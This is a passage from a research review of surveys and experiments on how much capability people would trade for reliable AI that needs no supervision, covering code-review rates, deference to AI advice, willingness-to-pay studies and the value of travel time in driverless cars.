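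Anthropic ran the study to support making auto mode the default in its product, and justified the change with the results and with evidence of how permissive users' own settings were. The testers may also have been less careful than usual, because they had no code of their own to lose and may have assumed that nothing in a paid study could do real damage. On the other hand, they knew that somebody was evaluating them and the commands were clearly dangerous, which should have raised the catch rate. With more than a thousand testers, the sampling error is only about two percentage points in either direction, but it is much less certain how well the result applies to people working on their own projects.

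The study also measured only one kind of supervision, approving single steps, which takes a few seconds each time. People who do this badly may still do better at reviewing finished work. Fast supervision can be worthwhile even when it catches little. In the worked example, a catch rate of 13.6% justifies spending almost four minutes on a task. But permission requests also interrupt other work and keep the user from walking away, so the time spent clicking understates the burden on the user.

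### Accepting wrong answers

People supervising an AI also need to recognise when they can't tell whether it is right. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested this in five experiments with 3,132 participants in total. Each person was given six questions about obscure visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could also ask an AI, and the researchers had chosen questions that this AI almost always got wrong.

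In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could consult it. In a repeat with prerecorded AI answers, the rates were 44% and 3%. Having the AI also made people less accurate. Across the groups with no money at stake, people with access to it were right 9.2% of the time, compared with 27.5% for people without it, so some must have given up correct answers of their own. Even so, in the one experiment that measured confidence, people with the AI rated theirs at 76 out of 100 on average, and people without it at 30.

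The last three experiments added a small incentive for accuracy. Participants in some groups earned $0.10 for each right answer, lost $0.10 for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining. In the fourth of the five experiments, which reminded people of these stakes before every question, the incentive had several effects on those with the AI:

| | No money at stake | $0.10 per answer at stake |
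|---|---|---|
| Times people consulted the AI, out of six | 5.27 | 4.53 |
| Declined to answer | 2% | 8% |
| Answered correctly | 11% | 16% |

With the same incentive but no AI, people declined 41% of the time and were right 27% of the time. On these averages, people lost about half a cent per question without the AI and about six cents with it. The results were similar in the fifth experiment, when the researchers displayed the AI's answer automatically. Marcoccia and colleagues had expected the AI to weaken the incentive's effect on declining, but found no sign of this in any of the three experiments.

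The incentive made people more careful, so their deference can change, and larger stakes might change it more. The experiments are weaker evidence about ordinary supervision, where the AI is usually right and accepting its answer is often sensible. Participants also had little to check the answers against, because the questions were film trivia. But the results suggest an advantage for systems that decline to answer when unsure. If the AI had said it didn't know, people would presumably have behaved more like the group without it and declined far more often.

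In Workday's survey, 77% of employees who use AI daily said they review its work at least as carefully as work done by humans, according to BetaNews' *Almost 40 percent of AI time savings lost to fixing low-quality output*. But 41% of the workers surveyed by Hinds and colleagues said they sometimes deliver AI-generated work they couldn't explain, and 12% said they had delivered output they believed was wrong. Time pressure probably explains some of this. Participants in programming contests had only a few hours to build, check and present their work, and checking seemed to be among the first things they cut, according to interviews in *Quick Build, Careful Check?* (2026).

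### Doubling output with less human review

If human supervision matters a lot, a company that produces much more AI-written code and reviews it less carefully should soon run into trouble. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 proposed code changes, from January 2024 to April 2026, at a software company that set out to double its developers' output with AI. Monthly changes per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3. In the researchers' most conservative model, developers' own use of AI accounts for an increase of about 1.5 times. The rest of the increase affected all developers at once, so the researchers could not tell how much of it was due to AI.

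Human review did not keep up. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. This suggests that people could carefully review only a fairly fixed number of changes and handled the extra work by approving more without comment. AI-written changes also took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance than comparable changes by the same authors.

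Despite this, the share of changes that developers later reverted did not rise, and it fell slightly across the company. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

Human review is also inconsistent in open-source projects. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes made jointly by people and AI closed without an explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) studied projects from 224 organisations developing AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes that did. This gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific contributors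 probably account for it. Among "fleet operators", who presumably run many agents at once, the review rate fell below 30%. That group's rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before the researchers could detect any AI-written changes, so AI does not fully explain their low rate.

At least three explanations could account for why reverts did not rise at the company that He and colleagues studied. Automatic review may have replaced human review, since the share of changes that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84% over the same period. Human reviewers may not have been catching many serious errors, as the results with dangerous commands suggest. Or the damage may not show up in reverts, which miss security holes, outages fixed in other ways, and code that becomes harder to maintain. Either of the first two explanations would make it reasonable to leave the AI alone more often, but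 only the first gives the company a reason to keep paying for any review. To tell them apart, researchers could plant known errors in a sample of changes and count how many the human and automatic reviewers each find.

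## What people say they want in surveys and interviews

Supervising AI takes time and misses many errors, so users have good reason to want systems they can leave alone. In interviews about AI, people mention unreliability as a worry more often than anything else, and many hope that AI will free up their time and attention. But most people also want to keep a part in the work rather than hand over a whole task. Researchers have rarely asked what people would give up to avoid checking AI's work.

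### Unreliability as the most common worry

The largest set of interviews comes from Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*. Over one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with an account for its Claude chatbot to be interviewed by a version of Claude, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. They described what they most wanted AI to do for them, then any ways AI could develop that would go against that wish or their values. Anthropic used Claude to sort the answers into categories.

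Unreliability came up in 26.7% of the interviews, ahead of jobs and the economy at 22.3% and loss of human autonomy at 21.9%. Respondents raised 2.3 concerns on average, and one interview could count towards several categories. For many respondents, unreliability was not the main concern. Concern about jobs was the best predictor of a person's overall attitude to AI. Unreliability therefore seems to bother many people without turning them against AI, at least among those who still use it.

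Anthropic's 26.7% includes people who complained about wrong answers as well as those who said that verifying them defeats the purpose of using AI, so it doesn't show how many object to checking. Anthropic also put some complaints about checking in other categories. Under misinformation, for example, it lists an American's complaint that an assistant that sounds sure but is often wrong creates a permanent "fact-check tax". In a separate count, just under a fifth of respondents said that AI could slow them down or merely make them busier, because they had to verify its work or because employers came to expect more. Almost all of them spoke from experience. Half of all respondents mentioned saving time as a benefit.

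The worry about autonomy includes the fear that AI will make decisions without oversight, which suggests that some respondents want AI to be supervised. But they don't necessarily want to supervise it themselves.

People's hopes are better evidence that they want AI they don't have to supervise. Of the respondents, 13.5% mainly wanted help organising their lives and reducing their mental burden, and 11.1% mainly wanted more free time. A manager in Denmark hoped that AI would handle "the mental load" and give back "undivided attention". An assistant that needed supervision would give back less attention, and might add to the fatigue that workers reported in the Boston Consulting Group's survey.

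People can worry about a system's errors and still prefer it to every alternative. Nearly half of the lawyers had experienced unreliable AI themselves, yet lawyers also reported the highest rate of actual benefits to their decisions. They apparently found a capable but unreliable assistant worth using, but nobody asked whether they would swap it for a slower one that made fewer mistakes. The sample also leaves out people who stopped using Claude because of its errors, who might have sacrificed the most for reliability.

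### How much of a task people would hand over

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* reports a survey of 289 US adults. Its 45 scenarios included booking travel and suggesting a diagnosis from symptoms. The main question was how much of the task respondents would want an AI to do if it could do all of it. They chose the entire task in 15.0% of cases, a lot of it in 25.8%, a moderate amount in 25.6%, a little in 17.7% and none in 16.0%.

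They also said what they would pay for an automated version, either once or as a monthly subscription. The table shows how much automation they wanted on average, from 0 (none of the task) to 4 (all of it), and the median amounts they would pay.

| Area of life | Desired automation (0–4) | One-time payment | Monthly payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | $5 | $3 |
| Communication | 2.37 | $6.50 | $5 |
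| Learning | 2.26 | $10 | $5 |
| Household | 2.09 | $10 | $5 |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | $10 | $5 |
| Work | 1.96 | $15 | $8.99 |
| Physical health | 1.95 | $10 | $5 |
| Creative work | 1.93 | $10 | $5 |
| Mental health | 1.51 | $5 | $2 |

Respondents disagreed in ways the averages don't show. In 17.0% of answers about personal finance, people wanted the AI to do everything, and in 18.7% they wanted it to do nothing, so an unsupervised bookkeeping agent might please some customers and repel about as many.

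Across all areas, the median amount respondents said they would pay was $10 once or $5 a month, and about three in ten answers were zero. For someone whose time is worth $60 an hour, $5 pays for five minutes a month. People usually overstate what they would pay when the question is hypothetical, so real payments might be lower still. On the other hand, respondents may have expected that a free chatbot or a subscription they already had would soon do these tasks anyway.

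People wanted the most automation in travel but would pay little for it, and they would pay more to automate work, where they wanted less automation. Those who wanted more automation were more likely to offer some money, but among people who made an offer, the desire for automation did not predict the amount. That depended more on how much money they expected the AI to save them.

Few people wanted the AI to do everything, even when asked to suppose that it could. Lack of trust seems to be a large part of the reason. Respondents rated their trust in an AI agent at 3.02 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.41 for a human worker and 3.43 for a person and an AI together. After adjusting for other factors, each extra point of trust in the agent was associated with about half a point more desired automation. Worry that life would become less exciting or fulfilling was associated with wanting less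 automation, but only about a sixth as strongly. These are correlations, but they suggest that people might hand over more to an agent they had good reason to trust.

People's written answers were mixed on oversight. The researchers asked everyone who wanted at least some automation how the AI should do the task, and one of them coded 2,156 usable answers. About 66% asked for help, guidance or suggestions, 48% asked the AI to carry out the task itself, and 26% asked for both. One person wanted an agent to find times for an appointment but "ask for my approval before confirming".

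The researchers concluded that people often want to stay involved or keep the final say, which suggests they don't simply want AI they never have to watch. However, only 8.8% of the answers explicitly kept a right to review, approve or override the AI's work. Other respondents may have taken this right for granted, since nobody asked them about it directly. The answers are stronger evidence that people want AI to work with them than that they want to inspect what it does.

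Keeping the final say can also take only a few seconds, as with the appointment. Someone who wants both the final say and a free morning might be satisfied with an agent that works alone and stops once for approval, before an action that is hard to undo.

Workers have similar wishes about their jobs. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford study, examined 844 tasks across 104 US occupations. According to the summary in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, workers most often preferred an equal partnership with an AI agent, and for nearly half of the tasks they wanted more human involvement than experts thought technically necessary. If the experts are right, making agents more reliable would not be enough to get these workers to step back. They may enjoy the work, want to protect their jobs or expect blame for mistakes. They may also know better than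 the experts where agents fail.

### When developers trust AI

Many software developers use AI every day and know what checking its output involves. Stack Overflow (2026), a question-and-answer site for programmers, asked in its latest annual survey how much people trusted AI's output at work. Of the 30,903 respondents, 14,304 answered that question. Among them, 48.0% trusted the output when they could easily verify it, 16.3% trusted it for low-risk tasks only, 16.3% for many tasks but not for important decisions, and 6.6% for many tasks including important decisions. Another 12.3% did not trust it for most work tasks.

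Nearly half of these developers therefore trust AI only if supervising it takes little effort. They may be limiting that effort by choosing tasks that are quick to check, in which case they would gain less from a system that needed no checking.

The tasks developers use AI for fit this reading. According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of those who develop with AI use it to write code in areas they already know, and 61% use it to find and fix bugs. Only 20% use it to deploy, run or repair live systems, where a mistake can immediately affect customers. But developers probably also spend more time on familiar code than on live systems, which could explain some of the gap.

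About a third of respondents limited their trust in AI according to the stakes, not whether they could check its work. Some of them might want AI to handle minor tasks unsupervised, but respondents were not asked whether they check those tasks too.

Stack Overflow adds up everyone who expressed some trust and compares the total, 87%, with 31% in 2025. The comparison probably exaggerates the change. In 2025, respondents seem to have chosen from a scale running from trust to distrust, and someone who trusts AI only after checking could reasonably have picked either side. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) reports that 46% of developers in the 2025 survey distrusted the accuracy of AI tools and that 66% had trouble with answers that were "almost right, but not quite". Such answers take a lot of effort to supervise, because a small error in good work is hard to find. The respondents may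 not represent developers in general, because frequent users of the site are more likely to see the survey, as Our World in Data points out.

A smaller Stack Overflow survey came closer to asking about capability and reliability together. *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026) reports that 68% of 1,100 developers and other technology professionals preferred predictable setups with a single agent to systems of several agents. Several agents can often take on more work than one, so this looks like a preference for reliability over capability. But single agents are also cheaper and easier to set up, and if the question called them "predictable", the wording encouraged people to choose them.

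In the same survey, 63% said they rarely or never let agents finish tasks without human intervention. That could reflect their own caution, their employer's rules or the agents' inability to finish. 82% of them were worried about accuracy.

### Accuracy or more features

A few surveys ask directly whether people care more about accuracy or about what else an AI can do. *Survey reveals you want one simple thing from AI* (Horne, 2026) describes a poll that asked readers of the technology site Android Authority what mattered most to them in an AI tool. Of more than 2,000 votes, 53% went to better answers, 22% to integrations with other products, 17% to an organised workflow and 8% to whatever was easiest. The voters were self-selected technology enthusiasts. "Better answers" is also ambiguous, since a more capable AI gives better answers to hard questions even if it makes just as many mistakes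 on easy ones.

People also ask for accuracy without being prompted. For *PRISM*, a public dataset from late 2023, 1,500 English-speaking online workers in 75 countries described how an AI should behave. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) found that 49% asked for truthfulness, about twice as many as asked for the next most common quality, a mixture of helpfulness and friendliness. Another 18% asked for prudence, which included admitting uncertainty and asking clarifying questions. One wrote, "If you do not know an answer, don't make one up".

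Respondents were asking for an AI that sometimes declines to answer, but they did not have to say how many unanswered questions they would accept. They could be annoyed by an AI that declined one question in five, even if each refusal was justified.

People may also fail to choose the accurate answers they say they want because they can't tell which answers are accurate. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale read 50 of the conversations that participants later had with AI models and found 12 answers that made factual claims. Nine of those contained at least one error, and in two cases the user picked the option with the most mistakes. The sample is tiny, but the result fits the evidence that people checking an AI's work miss many of its errors.

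### Whether stated priorities predict choices

Surveys would still be a useful guide if people who say that reliability matters more also chose more reliable systems. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) tests a broader version of this with the *PRISM* data. Participants first rated, from 0 to 100, how important it was for an AI's answers to be, for example, factual and informative, creative or safe. They then had a median of six conversations each. In each conversation, up to four models answered the same opening message, and the participant scored every answer from 1 to 100. The analysis covers 1,396 people and 29,347 answers.

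Chen and colleagues chose a measurable text feature to represent each of seven qualities. For "factual and informative", they counted numbers and capitalised words. They then estimated how many points an answer gained for having more of a feature, and whether it gained more from people who had given the matching quality a high priority. The extra gain averaged only 0.09 points (95% confidence interval −0.08 to 0.25) when both the feature and the priority were one standard deviation higher. An answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher, although the survey had not asked about length.

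The near-zero result partly reflects crude measures. The researchers did not check whether answers were correct, so an answer full of wrong dates would count as highly factual. When they instead measured each quality by how other participants perceived the model that wrote the answer, the average gain rose to 0.93 points, clearly above zero. People who cared more about a quality tended to favour models that others saw as strong in it.

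Someone who says that reliability matters may therefore choose the system that seems more reliable, even if it isn't. Participants perceived longer answers as more factual and informative, so a company could win over people who value accuracy by making its AI wordier. This matters more for an unsupervised system, because its users rarely look closely enough to tell whether its answers are accurate.

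Stated priorities did little to help predict individual choices. Without them, a model predicted which of two answers a person would score higher with 65.8% accuracy, and none of four ways of adding them detectably improved on that. More concrete statements were more informative. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave less credit for length in later ones. Similarly, asking how long someone would wait to avoid checking a particular job might reveal more than asking how important reliability is.

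Answers also scored lower when they contained more language typical of refusals or of disclaimers about being an AI, by about two points per standard deviation. Many of these answers were probably refusals on grounds of safety or controversy, which people may resent more than an "I don't know". Still, people who ask for an AI that knows its limits may rate it lower when it says it can't answer.

Participants did not have to act on the answers they rated or check them. Someone rating an AI's legal advice out of curiosity may prefer the longer answer but might choose differently before signing a contract.

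### Why surveys give no rate of exchange

None of these surveys measures how much capability people would give up to avoid supervising AI. In the worked example, one user would give up 20% of tasks for a reliable system, and another, whose employer requires supervision that catches little, would give up 39%. In a survey, both could name unreliability as their main worry, ask for truthful answers and say they trust AI only when they can check it.

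Importance ratings also don't show how many helpful answers someone would give up to avoid one false one. *PRISM* participants gave factual, informative answers an average importance of 88.7 out of 100, and helpful, relevant ones 89.6. They could rate every quality highly, and a few people gave every quality the same score.

The payments in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* are at least in dollars, but they are for automating a task, not for avoiding the work of checking it. To separate the two, the researchers would have had to ask each person for two prices for the same agent, one if its work needed 15 minutes of checking and one if it needed none. The difference would be what that person would pay to avoid the checking. To express it as lost capability, the researchers could have asked how many hours of delay or how many refused tasks would cancel it out.

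## Experiments that put a price on reliability and on not having to watch

Experiments come closer than surveys to measuring how much of one benefit people will give up for another, because they give people a reward they can lose or make them choose repeatedly between options that are each better in some way. Most of these experiments measure how much people value one part of the bookkeeper's choice at a time, such as a lower error rate or a trip on which nobody has to drive.

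### Bidding for an AI tool that makes mistakes

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), Anthis, Cha and colleagues had 577 US adults bid real money to use an AI tool that draws diagrams. Participants first watched the tool attempt ten diagrams, of which it got one, three or five wrong, depending on their group. They then saw a series of new diagrams and bid on each for the chance to have the tool draw it from a prompt they wrote. If the tool drew the diagram correctly, they won $0.50.

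The bidding followed the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method, in which a computer draws a random price for each task. If the bid is at least as high as the price, the participant pays the price, not the bid, and uses the tool. Otherwise the participant pays nothing and can't win. People do best by bidding exactly what the chance to use the tool is worth to them. Someone who values it at 25 cents might have to pay 30 after bidding 35, or miss it at a price of 20 after bidding 15.

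| Error rate seen | Average bid | Average winnings at that error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 30% | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 50% | $0.21 | $0.25 |

The last column shows what a bidder would offer if they cared only about average winnings and expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate they had just seen. From the best tool to the worst, average winnings fell by 20 cents but actual bids fell by only 6. People therefore paid more for a more reliable tool, but only about 30 cents for each extra dollar in expected winnings. Their bids were 18 cents below the amount in the last column for the best tool and 4 cents below it for the worst.

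Part of the reason may be that ten tasks are weak evidence of a tool's true success rate, so a sensible bidder would also rely on prior expectations. But participants would have had to give those expectations as much weight as about 23 more tasks to shrink the difference to 6 cents. Doubts about their own prompts don't explain the pattern on their own either. If participants had expected to write a good enough prompt only 30% of the time, the difference would have shrunk to 6 cents, but they would have bid between 7 and 14 cents, far less than they actually did.

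Bidding carelessly also cost little. If the random prices were spread evenly from 0 to 50 cents, someone who bid 27 cents for a chance worth 45 cents to them lost about 3 cents a task on average. Some participants may have just bid near the middle of the range.

In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey showed that people often abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, and judge it more harshly than a human adviser, which they called algorithm aversion. The bidders, by contrast, reacted too weakly to errors, if anything, perhaps because they are used to AI tools that sometimes fail.

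Anthis and colleagues also varied which diagrams the tool got wrong. For some participants it failed on the simplest ones, and for others on the most complex. They expected failures on simple diagrams to lower bids more because they are more surprising, but the average bids were $0.23 and $0.25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In an exploratory analysis, the type of failure seemed to matter only to people who rarely read or watch anything about AI.

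This result doesn't establish that people place no value on a system that fails only on hard tasks, because an average bid is a poor measure of that value. Suppose half the tasks are easy, and the tool always succeeds on those and always fails on the rest. Someone who knows this should bid nearly 50 cents on each easy task and nothing on the others, for an average of about 25 cents. Someone who knows only that the tool fails half the time should bid 25 cents on every task. Their average bids are about the same, but the first bidder never pays for a failure.

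The experiment puts a price on reliability, but not on not having to check the work. Participants could not check a diagram and have it redone, and they saw no results until the end of the study, so their catch rate in the formula was zero whatever they did. Disliking checking therefore gave them no reason to bid higher or lower.

People's beliefs about an AI's accuracy influence whether they hand over a task. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants could delegate grammar, travel and image questions to an AI. Those who believed more strongly that it would be right delegated substantially more. The link was weakest for the image questions, where most people already delegated. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, trust in AI and the wish for automation both predicted whether people would pay, but not how much.

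### Giving up pay to make checking easier

Psychologists measure how much people dislike mental work with a method called cognitive effort discounting. A person chooses between a hard task for a fixed reward and an easier task for less, for instance $1 against $0.50. The easier task's reward falls each time the person picks it and rises each time they pick the hard one. After several choices, the two options are about equally attractive, and the gap between their rewards is what the person would give up to avoid the extra effort.

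Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, applied this method to checking an AI's answers. Participants had to find the correct exit from a maze, and an AI suggested one. Sometimes the AI drew its path on the maze, so participants could quickly see whether the path went through a wall. Other times it listed the path in words, such as "left, left, up", and participants had to trace each step. After some practice, 76 people chose between doing a maze without the explanation for 100 credits and doing it with the explanation for fewer credits.

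In mazes of medium difficulty, people gave up about 19 more credits for the drawn path than for the written one (95% interval 10 to 28). They gave up about 17 more credits for a drawn path in a medium maze than in an easy one (interval 5 to 29). People therefore accept lower pay for work that is easier to check, and give up more when checking would otherwise be hard.

In the medium mazes, 100 credits were worth 10 cents, so 19 credits came to only about 2 cents, or six seconds' pay at the study's base rate of $4 for 20 minutes. The percentage of the reward that people give up should shrink as the reward grows, because reading an invoice takes the same effort whether the task is worth $10 or $1,000.

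The paper is also inconsistent about the harder option, which it describes sometimes as working with the AI's bare suggestion and sometimes as working alone. If people worked alone, the measured value would also include the value of the suggestion itself. The comparison between drawn and written paths is mostly unaffected, because the harder option was the same for both.

The rule for adjusting the offers is also a problem. Someone who picks the easier option at 50 credits and again at 25 should next get a lower offer, but the paper's formula raises it to 37.5. If the experiment used that formula, nobody could appear to give up more than about 67 of the 100 credits, and the results would understate how much some people dislike checking.

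In other experiments with the same mazes, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people accepted the AI's wrong answers less often when they earned 50 cents for each correct maze instead of 1 cent. Drawing the path had more than twice the estimated effect of the higher pay. When the software also marked in blue the part of the path beyond the first wall it crossed, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. The pay result is consistent with a theoretical model in *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), which predicts that rewarding verification leads workers to check more of what they delegate.

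These results fit the formula for when supervision is worthwhile. They also suggest that a capable system whose work is quick to check could compete with an unsupervised one. In the worked example, cutting the check from 15 minutes to 5 without lowering the catch rate would raise the value of a supervised task from $77.40 to $87.40. The user would then give up about 10% of tasks to use the narrow system, instead of 20%. But mazes are unusually easy to explain, since one line shows every step of the AI's answer. Some participants also enjoyed the mazes, so they probably minded the effort less than people do at work.

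### How choices become a rate of exchange

Effort discounting changes one price at a time. A discrete choice experiment can price several features together. Analysts assume that every option has a score, which adds up the contributions of its features and a random part for everything they did not measure. In the simplest version, the chance that a person picks option A over option B is

1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

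Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and an option that leads by one point has a 73% chance. Each feature's contribution to the score is called its coefficient, and analysts find the coefficients that best fit the choices people made. Dividing one coefficient by another gives the rate at which people would trade one feature for the other.

In a hypothetical experiment, people choose between AI agents that require different amounts of waiting and checking. Each minute of waiting lowers an agent's score by 0.01, and each minute of checking lowers it by 0.12. A minute of checking is then as bad as 12 minutes of waiting, so the average person would wait up to three more hours to avoid a 15-minute check.

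Transport researchers have long used the same calculation for trips. For *Use of travel time in a shared automated vehicle*, Öztürker, Nordhoff and colleagues (2026) took 104 people on two rides around the Dutch city of Delft in a car that seemed to drive itself. A hidden person was driving, but 74% of participants believed the setup was real. Each participant worked during one ride and relaxed during the other. Before and after the rides, they chose between hypothetical trips by shared driverless car, ordinary car, public transport and bicycle.

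For the driverless car, each minute of travel lowered the score by 0.0911 and each euro of cost lowered it by 0.321. Dividing the first number by the second gives €0.284 a minute, or €17.0 an hour. Economists call this the value of travel time. It is what a person would pay to shorten a trip by an hour, and it is lower when people mind the time less.

### What drivers would pay for automation

Daziano, Sarrias and Leard (2016), in *Are consumers willing to pay to let cars drive for them?*, used a choice model to estimate that the average household would pay about $3,500 for partial automation in a car and $4,900 for full automation. The $1,400 difference is roughly what that household would pay to hand over the rest of the driving once the car already does some of it.

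That is less than a third of the price of full automation. Households seem to value the initial help more than complete freedom from driving. The comparison is approximate because the researchers' partial automation may not match a system that drives while a person watches.

Households also differed widely. About a third had high demand for automation, a third had modest demand, and the rest had none. Many would pay more than $10,000 for full automation. Few buyers would therefore pay close to the average of $4,900, and a carmaker could do good business with an unsupervised car even if most people wouldn't pay extra for it.

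These amounts come from a survey rather than car sales, and they look low for the time involved. For someone who drives an hour a day for ten years, or 3,650 hours, $4,900 is about $1.34 an hour and the extra $1,400 is about 38 cents an hour. Buyers may expect to sell the car sooner, doubt that the technology will work, or give little weight to benefits many years away, and some like driving.

### How much longer a trip can take

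Studies of travel time give the closest published estimate of how much delay people will accept to free their attention. If travellers find riding in a driverless car less unpleasant than driving, they will accept a longer trip in it.

In *Assessing the effect of autonomous driving on value of travel time savings*, Kolarova, Steck and Bahamonde Birke (2019) used an online survey with two choice experiments and found that commuters would pay 41% less to save travel time in an autonomous car than to save time driving an ordinary one. On that basis, commuters would find a 51-minute autonomous ride about as burdensome as a 30-minute drive.

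Other estimates are much smaller. In *How Autonomous Driving May Affect the Value of Travel Time Savings* (2018), also about commuting, people viewed time in a shared autonomous car 10% less negatively than time spent driving. *Would being driven by others affect the value of travel time?* used ride-hailing trips with a human driver as a stand-in for driverless ones. It found that passengers would pay 13% less to save travel time than people driving their own cars would.

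In the figures from Delft, a minute of travel lowered the score by almost the same amount in a shared driverless car (0.0911) as in an ordinary car (0.0952). Öztürker and colleagues report that people would pay more to shorten a trip in the driverless car, €17.0 an hour compared with €13.0, but mainly because participants minded paying for the driverless car less.

Comparing the time coefficients directly, without converting them to money, is a better way to estimate how much longer a trip people would accept. After the test rides, participants who could work in the driverless car minded each minute less, and the coefficient fell to 0.0772, 19% below that for the ordinary car.

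| Study | Type of ride | How much less time costs than when driving | Ride as acceptable as a 30-minute drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolarova and colleagues | Autonomous car, commuting | 41% | 51 minutes |
| Öztürker and colleagues | Shared driverless car, working, after test rides | 19% | 37 minutes |
| *Would being driven by others affect the value of travel time?* | Ride-hailing with a human driver | 13% | 34 minutes |
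| *How Autonomous Driving May Affect the Value of Travel Time Savings* | Shared autonomous car, commuting | 10% | 33 minutes |

If the options differ only in travel time and who drives, the last column suggests that people would accept a trip a tenth to two-thirds longer to avoid driving.

For AI agents, the useful number is the cost of an hour of waiting relative to an hour of attention. In the worked example, waiting cost a twelfth as much, so it was worth accepting up to three hours of delay to avoid a 15-minute check. If waiting cost 59% as much, as it did for the commuters, the limit would be 25 minutes.

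The car studies probably understate how long people would wait for an AI agent that needs no supervision. A passenger has to sit in the car for the whole trip, while someone waiting for an agent can hold a meeting, go to lunch or go home. The true figure for office work is probably closer to three hours.

These studies compare riding with driving, not with watching a car drive itself, and this difference works in the other direction. If supervising a Level 2 car is less work than driving, people would accept a smaller delay to avoid it. A better experiment would compare a driverless car with one that people must watch.

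The attention a car demands seems to affect how much people expect to travel. Lehtonen, Wörle and colleagues (2022), in *Travel experience matters*, asked people about their expected travel after simulated rides in Level 3 cars and in Level 4 cars, which demand less attention. The results suggest that higher levels of automation may have a larger effect on how much people travel.

### When free attention is worth something

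Kolarova and colleagues found the 41% reduction in the value of travel time only for commuting, with no significant change for leisure or shopping trips. In Delft, the value of travel time fell when people could work in the driverless car, but not when they could use the time for leisure. A theoretical analysis in *On the impact of vehicle automation on the value of travel time* had predicted that the value would fall for people who could work in the car, but not necessarily for those who relaxed there.

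This makes sense if free attention is valuable mainly to people who have something else to do with it. A commuter may use it to answer email that would otherwise take up part of the evening. An employee who no longer has to check an AI's work can usually turn to another task, so the commuting figures seem the better guide for office work. Someone who uses an AI to plan a holiday may have nothing more pressing to do, or may enjoy looking through the suggestions.

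People may also need to try a system before they know how much they value not having to watch it. The benefit of working in the Delft car appeared only after the test rides. Before the rides, participants did not distinguish significantly between working and relaxing. Participants who could concentrate fully during the rides also came to dislike time in an ordinary car more, and the value they placed on avoiding an hour of it rose from €13.0 to €17.3. If AI agents have a similar effect, surveys of people who have always had to check an agent's work may underestimate what they would give up to avoid checking once they had experienced the alternative.

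The Delft experiment is small, though, and its choices were still hypothetical. In a separate control group, the cost of a trip did not significantly affect which mode people chose. The value of time is calculated by dividing by the cost coefficient, which was close to zero, so the researchers could not have calculated a reliable value for that group.

Trust may partly explain why studies disagree. *Impact of trust and travel experiences on the value of travel time* reports that researchers had reached no consensus on whether autonomous cars raise or lower the value of travel time, or by how much. Enam, Ardeshiri and colleagues found that enthusiasts put a lower value on time in an automated car, while cautious travellers put a higher one, perhaps because they want the trip to end sooner.

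An experiment with car interiors separates the effect of trust from that of free attention fairly well. *On the impact of vehicle automation on the value of travel time* compared automated cars with chauffeur-driven cars that had the same work or leisure interior, according to the summary by Öztürker and colleagues. Passengers have nothing to do in either car, yet they put a higher value on travel time in the automated one, meaning they minded the trip more. The most likely reason is that they felt less at ease without a human driver. People may similarly place less value on an AI agent that doesn't need watching until they believe that it doesn't.

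Kolarova (2021) also found in her doctoral thesis, *Measuring, analysing and explaining the value of travel time savings*, that trust affects how people perceive time in an autonomous car, and that the enjoyment of driving partly offsets the benefits of riding. *Reduced value of time for autonomous vehicle users* goes further and argues that the value of time may stay the same or even rise. This argument rests on theory and scattered earlier reports, and according to the paper, field data will have to settle the question.

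### Choices about medical and financial AI

In medicine, people may prefer supervised AI. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* cites surveys in which people accepted medical AI more readily when it assisted professionals than when it replaced them. If patients would choose a less accurate AI so that a doctor could review its advice, they would be trading reliability for supervision.

*The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (Carroll, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) comes close to measuring this. It reports a discrete choice experiment with 829 people in the US, China, Germany and Australia on AI for medical, financial and educational uses. The options differed in how well they met 11 ethical principles. On average, people cared most about privacy, fairness and transparency. But 47% were in a group with no particular preference for any principle except responsibility, which includes accountability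 and liability.

This group apparently cared that somebody would answer for the AI's mistakes. Carroll and colleagues describe its members as ethically disengaged and likely to leave such matters to regulators, which means they want somebody else to supervise. A bank that insured its customers against errors by an AI adviser might satisfy them without asking them to read anything.

Accuracy was not one of the 11 principles, so the experiment can't show how much of it people would give up for a doctor's oversight. An experiment that included both would have to state the accuracy of the final decision, after any review. Suppose one AI is right 90% of the time and a doctor reviews its advice, while another is right 94% of the time without review. If the doctor corrects half the first AI's errors and adds none, the reviewed advice is right 95% of the time. A patient who picks the first AI has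 then chosen the more accurate option, even though that AI is less accurate before review.

They would also have to add a fee or a longer wait for the doctor's review, because the review otherwise places no burden on the patient.

### Paying to keep control

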